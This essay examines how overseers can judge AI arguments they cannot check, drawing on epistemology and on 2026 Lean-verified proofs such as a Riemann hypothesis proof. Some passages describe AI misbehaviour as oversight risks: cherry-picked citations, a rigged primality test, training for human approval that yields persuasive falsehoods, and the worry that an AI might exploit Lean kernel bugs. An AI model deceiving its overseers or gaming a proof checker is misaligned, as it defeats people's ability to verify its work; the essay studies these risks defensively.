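# Evaluating AI justifications that humans cannot fully verify

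## Two standards for judging evidence

AI systems now present conclusions with arguments that people cannot fully check. An argument may run to hundreds of pages or use methods that no human has learned. The person or institution that must still decide whether to accept the conclusion is called the overseer. AI safety researchers have not settled what an overseer may base this decision on. Philosophers in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, have debated a very similar problem since the 1970s, and most of the useful distinctions come from that debate.

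Suppose an engineer at a safety regulator asks an AI whether a redesigned cooling system would keep a reactor below its temperature limit if two pumps failed at once. The AI answers yes and attaches a 200-page argument. The engineer can follow about twenty pages, which cover some hand calculations, the properties of the metals, and the layout of the pipes. She finds no mistake there. The other 180 pages describe a simulation of the coolant flow that uses a method the AI devised for the purpose, and she could not work through them in a year.

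All 200 pages are justification in a broad sense, meaning whatever an AI offers, or its overseer has, as grounds for accepting the AI's claim. But the engineer might want two quite different things from them. *Checkable evidence* is evidence whose support for a claim a competent human can test with the time and tools at hand. *Truth-conducive evidence* is evidence that in fact makes a claim more likely to be true, whether or not a human can see why. (Epistemologists mostly apply the word to ways of forming beliefs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a truth-conducive process is one that yields mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true ones to false.)

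Checkability depends on who is checking. With six more months and a colleague who knows fluid dynamics, the engineer could check some of the 180 pages that she can't check now. Truth-conduciveness depends only on how the evidence is connected to the reactor. Truth-conducive evidence can still point to a false conclusion. For example, a good smoke alarm going off is truth-conducive evidence of fire, even when the cause is burnt toast.

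Evidence can have both properties, either one, or neither. Evidence with both is the easy case. If an AI claims that a very large number is not prime and gives two factors, anyone with a computer can multiply them, and a correct product proves the claim. The engineer's twenty pages also have both properties, if they are as good as they look, though they are much less conclusive.

The 180 pages may be truth-conducive without being checkable, and the same may be true of much of the AI that scientists already use. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* describes simulations and image classifiers whose computations are too fast and complex for any human to fully grasp how they reach their results. A classifier's positive result on a tissue sample may well raise the odds that a tumour is there, but nobody could establish that by examining the classifier's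 computations.

Evidence that is checkable but not truth-conducive is harmless when checking exposes the problem and dangerous when the evidence passes the check. The blogger Elizabeth, who calls ease of checking "epistemic legibility" and treats it as a virtue separate from being correct, gives Carol Dweck's *Mindset* as an example of the harmless kind. She thinks the book is very wrong, but she credits Dweck with describing the experiments so exactly that a critic can point to where they go wrong. For the dangerous kind, suppose the AI has searched a thousand published measurements of a metal's conductivity and cited only the twelve that favour the new design. The engineer can look up all twelve and find every citation accurate, yet learn next to nothing about the metal.

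For evidence with neither property, Elizabeth points to public health agencies early in the covid pandemic. They held that the virus could not be "airborne" because its particles were larger than five microns, and gave no source for the number. A researcher who later spent dozens to hundreds of hours on it traced the figure, probably, to studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens do. (Her own grid sorts whole works by whether their conclusions are true. That is a slightly different matter, since good evidence will sometimes back a false conclusion.)

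### Internalism, externalism and reliabilism

Epistemologists use "justification" more narrowly, for a status that a belief has or lacks. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee describe the dispute between internalists and externalists as one about which states, events and conditions can contribute to that status. Internalists count only what is internal to the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* formulates their view as the claim that if two people are internal duplicates, the same beliefs are justified for both. Some internalists take "internal" to mean whatever a person can reach by reflection, while others take it to mean her mental life as a whole. Externalists hold that internal duplicates can differ in justification because only one of them is properly connected to the world.

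The most relevant externalist theory is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it has a high truth-ratio, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. Sight, memory and careful reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left the threshold vague, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it must be well above one half, though it need not be 1.

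Goldman treats inference separately because good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. He requires that the process behind an inferred belief be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that true inputs tend to give true outputs, and that the input beliefs themselves be justified. This standard is hard to meet in a 200-page argument. A flawless derivation on page 150 doesn't justify its conclusion if it starts from a number that was guessed on page 12.

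Checkable evidence corresponds roughly to internalism, and truth-conducive evidence to reliabilism. The fit is looser for internalism because the engineer can use a laboratory, a reference book and her colleagues, so much of what she can check is external in the philosophical sense. Both checkability and internalism still require that people be able to access the grounds they rely on. Two well-known pairs of thought experiments test this requirement from opposite directions.

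### Reliable beliefs without reasons

Laurence BonJour, an internalist, argued against externalism with a series of examples about clairvoyants, which Hauptli (2013) reviews in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha believes by clairvoyance that the President is in New York, despite evidence that he is somewhere else. Maud believes the same thing and keeps trusting her power, although her friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. Both beliefs are true, but an externalist can still deny that they are justified, because each woman ignores good reasons to reconsider. Goldman's theory already covered such cases, since it holds that a belief is not justified if the person has another reliable process available that would have led her to drop it.

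So BonJour described a case without the contrary reasons. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain kinds of subject. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he forms the belief that the President is in New York, and nothing else he knows bears on where the President is. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, working under conditions in which it never fails.

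BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is not justified, because Norman can see no basis for it. He then supposed that Norman also believed, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and had to bet on one of the two beliefs. BonJour thought it would be rational to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even though the clairvoyant belief is by stipulation more reliable. Norman can't use that reliability to decide what to do if he is unaware of it.

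The companion case is Keith Lehrer's, from 1990, and *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* reprints it in full. An experimental surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the reading. Truetemp does not know the device is there. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he accepts the thoughts without ever checking a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has correct information but does not know that it is correct.

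Internalists take the two cases to show that a reliable source is not enough for justification, in Norman's case, or for knowledge, in Truetemp's. The main reply is that the intuitions behind these examples do not hold up when the details change. Wallis points out in *Internalism and Irrationality* that most adults distrust clairvoyance. If Norman's belief came instead from an unnamed process stipulated to be perfectly reliable, it would no longer be obvious whether the belief was justified. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, gives a more everyday example. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. Nobody thinks them irrational for believing this, though hardly any of them know about the sense they are using, and many hold that there are only five senses, which would rule it out.

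Other externalists accept the verdict and add a requirement. Jack Lyons says the belief must come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, which rules out a newly installed device. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp lacks intellectual virtue, either because he never acquired his accuracy as a skill or because he is so incurious about it. The paper grants that the case still counts against simple process reliabilism.

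Fogelin's reply seems right about our sense of where our legs are, and it shows that people have no general duty to check every source they rely on. But people have relied on that sense successfully all their lives, while an overseer has no such history with a new AI system. The intuition about Truetemp therefore still largely holds for sources that are new and opaque.

Oversight fails in the same way when an AI is nearly always right but its overseer has no reason to think so. If the engineer accepts the AI's 180 pages without such a reason, she would have accepted 180 pages from a bad system just as readily. If she rejects them, she may lose a correct answer and perhaps a safer reactor. BonJour allowed that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, much as one uses a thermometer, although Norman could not use himself that way. Unlike Norman, the engineer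 is already outside the system she is judging, but she lacks the observer's knowledge, which a record of the AI's past answers might supply. The 180 pages may also contain excellent reasons for the answer, whereas Norman has none for his belief.

### Good reasons and false beliefs

Descartes imagined a demon who feeds a person false experiences, and asked how anyone could know that this was not happening to them. The *new* evil demon problem is whether a deceived person's beliefs are justified, assuming that most people are not deceived. Stewart Cohen thought of it while he was a graduate student and published it first with Lehrer in 1983, then at greater length in 1984.

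Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* presents the problem through two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma is an ordinary adult walking around a park. Her eyes work, the light is good, and she forms true beliefs about the things around her. Vicki is her psychological duplicate in another possible world, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients, and a computer wired to her senses gives her the same perceptions that Norma has. Vicki cannot detect any of this, and almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false, including that she is in a park.

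Most epistemologists who have discussed the case feel that Vicki is no less justified than Norma, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*. Like Norma, she takes her experience at face value and has no reason to do otherwise. But the processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable in her world. Her case therefore seems to show that a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process, which contradicts reliabilism. The Norman and Truetemp cases seemed to show only that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

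Many reliabilists try to keep the verdict and adjust the theory. Goldman proposed in 1986 that a process need only be reliable in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable there, so Vicki counts as justified. He gave up the idea two years later, partly because of an example about aliens whose world contains clairvoyance waves, which they use to detect things as accurately as humans do with light. Clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, so his proposal would count the aliens' beliefs as unjustified, which looks like prejudice.

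A blunter reply has more to offer an overseer. Graham calls it "heroic", a label he borrows from Ernest Sosa. Its defenders say Vicki is rational but not justified, because the whole point of justification is to be a good route to the truth, and she is not on one. They think people who call her justified have confused reasoning well with being well placed to reach the truth. Goldman came close to this view in 1988, when he called beliefs like hers "weakly" justified, meaning that they are held blamelessly but badly produced. BonJour objected that, intuitively, Vicki has as much justification as anyone, not a lesser kind. Robert Audi's objection is perhaps more telling. He argues that someone who has been brainwashed is blameless too, and that Vicki's beliefs surely have more in their favor than that person's.

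An overseer does not need to settle the philosophers' dispute over the word. Both camps agree that Vicki reasoned well and got nearly everything wrong, and this is the failure to worry about. The engineer with twelve accurate citations fails in the same way. She competently does every check available to her and still accepts a false claim, because whatever produced the material would have made it equally convincing whether or not the claim was true. Training an AI to win human approval might be enough to cause this failure, even without a demon.

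The analogy is limited because the computer controls everything Vicki perceives and she will never find out, whereas the engineer has other sources and somebody will eventually switch off two pumps. Still, the comparison shows that more checking helps in some cases more than in others. Truetemp could solve his problem within a week by buying a thermometer. Vicki could inspect the park more and more carefully all her life, but every inspection would confirm the last one, so she needs a source of information that the computer does not control.

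### Truth, argument and entitlement

Some philosophers no longer try to choose between internalism and externalism. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, judges that both sides have compromised so much that pluralism about justification is now a serious option. Sosa's pluralism is about knowledge, and the *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* present it as a way to accommodate both views. "Animal" knowledge needs only the right connection to the truth, while "reflective" knowledge also requires the knower to have a perspective on that connection. On this account, Truetemp would have animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge.

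In AI oversight, it helps to distinguish further between three questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether the claim is true, which depends on the reactor itself. The correct answer, known independently of the argument being judged, is called ground truth. The second is whether the argument is good, meaning that its premises are true and each step supports what comes after it. This doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the argument. The third is whether the overseer is entitled to accept the claim, which depends on the evidence she herself has.

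Any of these can be good while another is bad. In a standard example of the kind that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So the claim is true and Smith was entitled to believe it, but his argument was bad because it rested on a false premise. *What are we actually evaluating when we say a belief tracks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the claim is false. Chris declares a frozen lake safe to cross, with all the information anyone could reasonably have. The group crosses safely, but on the way back half an hour later, the ice cracks and someone falls in. The ice had formed in an unusual way and had a structural flaw that nobody knew about. Chris was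 as entitled to the belief as people usually get, even though it was false all along.

The engineer may be in the reverse position. It is quite possible that the cooling system works and all 200 pages are sound, but that she is still not entitled to sign, because she cannot check nine tenths of the support and has nothing to put in its place. If her director had forbidden her to check anything, she would be blameless for not checking, but she would have no better grounds for accepting the claim.

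The engineer's entitlement also depends on which grounds she actually uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman who sees a blue jay in her back yard but believes there is an animal there because a notorious liar told her so. Seeing the jay gave her every reason to believe it, but she didn't base her belief on that. An engineer who verifies her twenty pages and then signs because the AI sounded confident does much the same thing.

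Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI. Such a method might cut a long argument into pieces small enough for a person to check, or set a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's work. It must bring more of the evidence within the overseer's reach, and it must also ensure that what passes her checks tends to be true. Forethought, a research organisation, sees a similar pair of problems in AI tools that help people work out what is true. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it expects that building useful systems will eventually stop being the hard part, and that the remaining problems will be getting people to trust the right ones and making sure that those are truth-tracking. Progress in bringing evidence within reach is fairly easy to observe, since one can ask overseers what they were able to follow. Measuring whether the conclusions they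 accept tend to be true requires the ground truth, which is missing in the cases where an overseer most needs help.

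## Mathematical proofs that no person can read in full

For about fifty years, mathematicians have worked with arguments too long for anyone to read, so they have more practice than most people with the engineer's problem. They also have an advantage over her, because they can write a proof in enough detail for a simple program to check every step, even if nobody follows the whole. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of this kind for famous conjectures, and at least one is too long for anyone to read in a working life.

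### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one configuration from a fixed list, and that nothing on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample, so there is no counterexample. According to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025), the list had 1,936 entries, and checking them took thousands of hours of computing. Two years after the proof, Haken remarked that the computer could also print the proof itself, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

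The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it holds. The idea comes from Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that a surveyable proof need not be short or easy, but people must be able to recognise and reproduce it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepts it relies partly on an experiment, in which a machine ran a program and gave a certain output, and so has changed what counts as a proof.

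He also imagined a community of Martians whose best mathematician, Simon, is so good that his colleagues start to accept new results because "Simon says" so. The best reason to treat citing a computer differently from citing Simon seems to be that people wrote the computer's program and can inspect it, so they know why its output should be right. An AI that simply announces a theorem is much closer to Simon.

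### One number tested two ways

Mathematicians accept proofs that run to thousands of pages and surely contain slips, and most of them came to accept the four-colour theorem. But they don't accept a probabilistic proof, in which a random test leaves a tiny, known chance of error. In 1997, Don Fallis argued that no reason having to do with truth or knowledge justifies this difference. The random test may well be more reliable than the long proof.

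A dialogue in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, shows how close the two kinds of evidence can be. In it, Claude has to convince an increasingly sceptical user that $N = 474{,}397{,}531$ is prime.

The standard random test is Miller–Rabin, which Claude did not use. Here $N-1$ = 2 × 237,198,765, so the tester picks a random base $a$ between 2 and $N-2$, raises it to the power 237,198,765, and keeps the remainder after division by $N$. If $N$ is prime, that remainder must be 1 or $N-1$, so any other remainder proves that $N$ is composite, the product of smaller numbers. This works because squaring the result gives $a^{N-1}$, which leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem if $N$ is prime, and in that case only 1 and $N-1$ have squares that leave remainder 1. When $N-1$ is divisible by 4, the test needs a few extra squarings.

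A prime passes every time. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so it passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$. For 20 rounds that is less than one in $10^{12}$.

It is tempting to conclude that a number which has passed 20 rounds has less than one chance in a trillion of being composite. This is a mistake. The figure is the chance that a composite number passes, and the question was how likely a number that passed is to be composite. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

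$$P(\text{composite} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{composite})\,P(\text{composite})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{composite})\,P(\text{composite}) + P(\text{prime})}$$

The chance that a passing number is composite depends on how common composites were among the numbers tested. Suppose someone draws random odd numbers of 1,024 bits, which have about 308 digits. Roughly one in 355 is prime, so there are about 354 composites for each prime. After 20 rounds, the chance that a passing number is composite could be as high as 354 × $4^{-20}$, or about three in ten billion. That is still tiny, but it is over 350 times the commonly quoted figure of $4^{-20}$. After a single round, the bound would allow almost 99% of passing numbers to be composite, though in practice most composites fail far more often than the bound requires. If the number tested is the product of two large primes,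 it is certainly composite, however many rounds it passes.

The bound also assumes that the bases are random. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime base below 307. An AI that chose both the number and the bases could therefore present a long list of passed rounds for a composite number.

Claude's answer to the sceptic was a *Pratt certificate*, which contains no randomness. It lists the prime factors of $N-1$, which is $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 251^3$, and a witness, $a$ = 46,305,020. The reader multiplies the factors to confirm the product. Then she checks that $a^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 after division by $N$, and that $a^{(N-1)/p}$ does not for $p$ = 2, 3, 5 and 251. The exponents in those four checks are 237,198,765, 158,132,510, 94,879,506 and 1,890,030. (A computer does each one instantly. Bowers and Ludäscher suggest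 a pocket calculator, which would take patience.)

These checks prove that $N$ is prime. When $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on are divided by $N$, the remainders repeat with some period. The first check shows that the period divides $N-1$, and the other four rule out every smaller divisor, so the period is exactly $N-1$. The powers of $a$ therefore leave $N-1$ different remainders, none of which shares a factor with $N$. These must be all the numbers from 1 to $N-1$, so $N$ has no smaller factor except 1. The reader also has to know that 2, 3, 5 and 251 are prime. For bigger factors, the certificate would include smaller certificates of the same kind.

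The check for $p$ = 2 uses the same power as a Miller–Rabin round with base 46,305,020. The two methods therefore share some arithmetic, but mathematicians call only one of them a proof.

Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that acceptable proofs are *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. The Pratt certificate has this property, but a list of 20 bases that $N$ has passed does not, because the reader must also believe that the author drew them at random and left out no failures. If a composite number passes a quarter of the time, a dishonest author could collect 20 passes in about 80 tries. A reader can get excellent evidence by drawing her own bases, but the next reader would have to trust her.

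Easwaran concedes most of what Fallis said about reliability. An honestly run random test may be less likely to mislead than 300 pages of human argument. But readers of a transferable proof don't have to rely on the author's honesty or care. That can seem overly scrupulous among colleagues who trust each other, but it is most of what an overseer wants when the author is an AI whose honesty is in question.

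### What a proof assistant checks

Claude's sceptic then asked why a valid certificate implies that a number is prime, and asked for a proof of that too. Claude responded with a project in Lean, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. It has five parts that matter here, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can illustrate all of them.

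The *formal statement* says what the proof is supposed to prove. The one for the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines of code, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

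Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and the hypothesis is that wherever $ζ(s)$ equals zero, the real part of $s$ is one half, apart from well-understood exceptions at the negative even numbers. The statement would be false without the clause about those exceptions. The clause $s \neq 1$ is included because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

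*Definitions* give the symbols their meaning. The definition of ζ comes from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. *Axioms* are what the proof may assume. Lean has three standard ones, and a user can make it list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list includes any false axiom the author has added, and it also shows whether the author has left a gap using the placeholder "sorry", which Lean allows in unfinished proofs.

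A person or an AI then writes a proof in whatever style is convenient, and Lean expands it into a *proof term*, a single object that makes every inference explicit. Lean treats a statement as a type, in roughly the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. A comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks whether the proof term has the type that the statement specifies. Even many mistakes in the AI or the rest of Lean would not put the theorem at risk, because the kernel should reject a wrong proof term.

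A pass therefore establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms under the given definitions, as long as the kernel has no relevant bug. However long the proof is, an overseer only has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

### Bugs in the checker

The proviso about bugs became less theoretical in August 2026, when two rounds of bugs in the Lean kernel came to light. De Moura (2026), who created the kernel, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting worry that an AI under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to.

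One response is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Another is to prove that a kernel is correct. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a Lean kernel with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The official Lean kernel checked this correctness proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura points out that the compiler could still introduce errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation follows the same procedure.

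Yu and Jia see a regress in machine checking, because every checker depends on compilers, operating systems and processors, all of which have failed before. A kernel bug in the proof assistant Coq briefly let through incorrect theorems in the early 2010s, and Intel's 1994 Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. They conclude that trust in machine-checked proofs will stay "precariously dependent" on software and hardware that nobody can examine completely. That seems too pessimistic. No checker in the set has to be perfect, since a false theorem survives only if all of them fail on the same proof, and this quickly becomes less likely as the checkers differ more from each other. Mathematicians have relied for centuries on human referees, who fall far short of this standard.

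### Whether the formal statement means what people say it means

The kernel cannot detect when a formally correct statement means something other than what was intended. Suppose an author defined ζ by its familiar series, $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, and gave it the value 1 wherever the series does not converge. The two lines of code for the Riemann hypothesis would look exactly the same. But the series never equals zero where it converges, so this ζ would have no zeros, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would be easy to prove. Every kernel would accept the proof, because it would be valid for ζ as defined in the code.

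Mismatches between a problem and its formal version are common where nobody has checked carefully. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh audited miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 competition problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean. The two versions disagreed in more than half of the problems. When the researchers required AI systems to start from the ordinary wording and prove a faithful formal version, the best accuracy was about 36%. It rose to about 70% after they corrected the benchmark. On the uncorrected benchmark, an AI could earn credit for proving a statement that was easier than the problem or different from it.

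The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much easier to trust. Loeffler and Stoll wrote it for Mathlib before any AI had offered a proof, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so they could not have worded it to fit one. They also proved familiar facts about their ζ in Lean, including Euler's product formula, $\zeta(2) = \pi^2/6$ and the functional equation. The ζ in the trick definition above would not satisfy the functional equation. Checking whether known facts hold under a definition is a good general way to judge it.

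A theorem's wording deserves more suspicion when it comes from the same source as the proof. The November 2026 release that proved the Riemann hypothesis also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ, and supplies its own statements for three of them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that lie off the line where the real part is 1/2, including a column of zeros with real part 0. The strict inequality is correct, because changing "less than" to "at most" would make the statements false. A reader has to know the subject well to see that, and she can't learn it from the kernel's verdict.

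### How people checked the proofs of 2026

People have read some of the year's AI proofs much more thoroughly than others. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was about 42%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes what followed. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers examined particular gaps, and Lean verified a formal version. A separate proof by a different method later reached the same bounds. This is about as much support as a new theorem gets, and people could follow most of it.

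On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. The write-up has 166 pages and the Lean code 616,000 lines. Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read it all. The proof also shows why people have to read the statement of the theorem. The result covers fluids driven by a smooth outside force, whereas most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out. The official prize problem allows either version.

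On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), an article on the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that a prose version runs to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish the prose version.

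In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the system and its library, certify both the statement and the proof. The checking took about a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Volunteers then put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Finally, several kernels accepted the raw file, working from an inert export so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

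Some of the checking was routine, according to Sutherland's log from the first day. All 175,187 modules compiled. One independent kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Another checker reached its step limit on five modules but accepted them after he raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one construction in the proof.

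Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. This reliance on Claude would be a serious objection if con-leche had been the only checker. But the official kernel also checked every module, and nanoda is a separate program that Breitner lists among the checkers people used before con-leche existed. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without using Claude.

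This comes close to Easwaran's transferability, because nobody has to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for anything. Still, the expert is convinced because a program ran and gave a certain output, without having considered the steps herself. Tymoczko's description of the four-colour theorem fits the Riemann hypothesis even better, and the main change since 1976 is that the evidence about the program has become much stronger.

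Most AI proofs have had far less attention than this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It says that AI-written Lean code carries an important signal only after certain tests, which nobody had done systematically for OpenAI's papers. By mid-November, three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

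### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

Humans have studied a smaller set of results more closely. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each in its own chapter, and the main results of all ten have Lean proofs. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no confirmed substantive error that remains in any main result. The Sienickis helped organise the reviews and wrote some of the material themselves, so their audit is not independent.

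Their most useful idea is to separate three things that people conflate when they say a result "checks out". The formal theorem is the proposition that Lean's kernel accepted. The published theorem is the one stated and argued for in the manuscript. The advertised claim is the broader achievement described in the announcement. To tell whether the formal theorem matches the published one, reviewers have to compare their mathematical meaning. They also have to judge whether the published theorem justifies the advertised claim, which depends on earlier work, novelty and importance, none of which Lean checks. In Chapter 5, for example, the reviewers thought the proofs were very probably correct but objected to how the chapter presented its originality, since some of its main tools were already well established.

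Chapter 4 shows why the exact theorem matters. It disproves a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. Another researcher, Zhou, independently found a single pair of counterexamples with help from an AI. Zhou's pair is enough to confirm that the conjecture is false, even if OpenAI's argument is flawed, but it doesn't confirm the infinite family.

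In Chapter 8, one reviewer asked for major revisions because several analytic passages were too compressed to check. Another asked for only minor revisions, and neither found an error. The Sienickis record the verification as incomplete, but this concerns the written argument, which the Lean proof does not depend on. If the formal theorem matches the published one, the result is true whether or not those passages can be repaired. So the engineer's first two questions can have different answers here. The Lean proof bears on whether the claim is true, while the reviewer was asking whether the argument is good.

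The strangest episode is in Chapter 6, on games that players repeat many times in parallel. An early audit objected that a key condition pointed the wrong way. In the manuscript, the condition reads

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|} \sum_{i \notin D} P(\overline{W_i} \mid W_D) > \delta.$$

The bar over $W_i$ means "not", so the condition concerns the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to concern the probability of success. The Sienickis' objection was plausible for the formula they read, and someone could even have built a counterexample to that formula. But it wasn't OpenAI's formula, and they withdrew the objection after seeing the typeset page. Human review is fallible too, and this mistake happened at a step that few people would think to check. The audit is right to keep the withdrawn objection on record and explain the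 withdrawal, since anyone who had read only the first version would still believe that Chapter 6 contains an error.

### Correctness without understanding

Few of the mathematicians who are unhappy about these proofs think the proofs are wrong. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent, accepts that the correctness of a formally verified proof does not depend on its author's reputation or diligence. But in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he proposes that mathematicians publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof is still "incomplete" if nobody can explain it properly, even after a proof assistant has checked it.

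Tao argues that mathematicians use proofs to solve problems, but also to develop techniques, train students and add to a shared body of theory. In the past, solving a hard problem usually advanced the other goals too, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. Tao expects AI to break this connection, because it can be very good at solving problems without doing much for the other goals. He describes a pipeline in which people verify a result, explain it, digest it and finally work it into the standard theory, and he predicts that proofs will pile up at every stage. He also thinks a proof can be too smooth, because human authors tend to leave traces of where they struggled, which help readers see where to slow down.

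Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* that twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter in September 2026 that called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that most of the knowledge in mathematics is in the proofs, which contain methods and connections that the theorems only summarise. Gamburd argues that an AI trained on a proof checker's verdict gets no reward for writing readable proofs, so he expects that people will not read future proofs and would not be able to follow them if they tried.

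Li and colleagues measured the difference by having three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* afresh and comparing the results with the proofs in a classic English edition. About 40% of the AI citations went to definitions and other starting points, against 13% in the human text, so the AIs tended to argue from first principles where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem. But about 68% of the proofs by the model they studied most closely followed the same path as Euclid's and differed only in the level of detail of their citations. The study supports the complaint that AI proofs have a style of their own, but it didn't test whether people found them harder to follow, and it provides little evidence about whether anyone could learn from them.

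There is also evidence for trusting the checker. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, admitted to small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof, and simplified it along the way with Lean as a guide. So a formal check can come before people fully understand a proof and then help them understand it. Some mathematicians already treat formal verification as a condition of publishing. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on fluid equations with Alpöge, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

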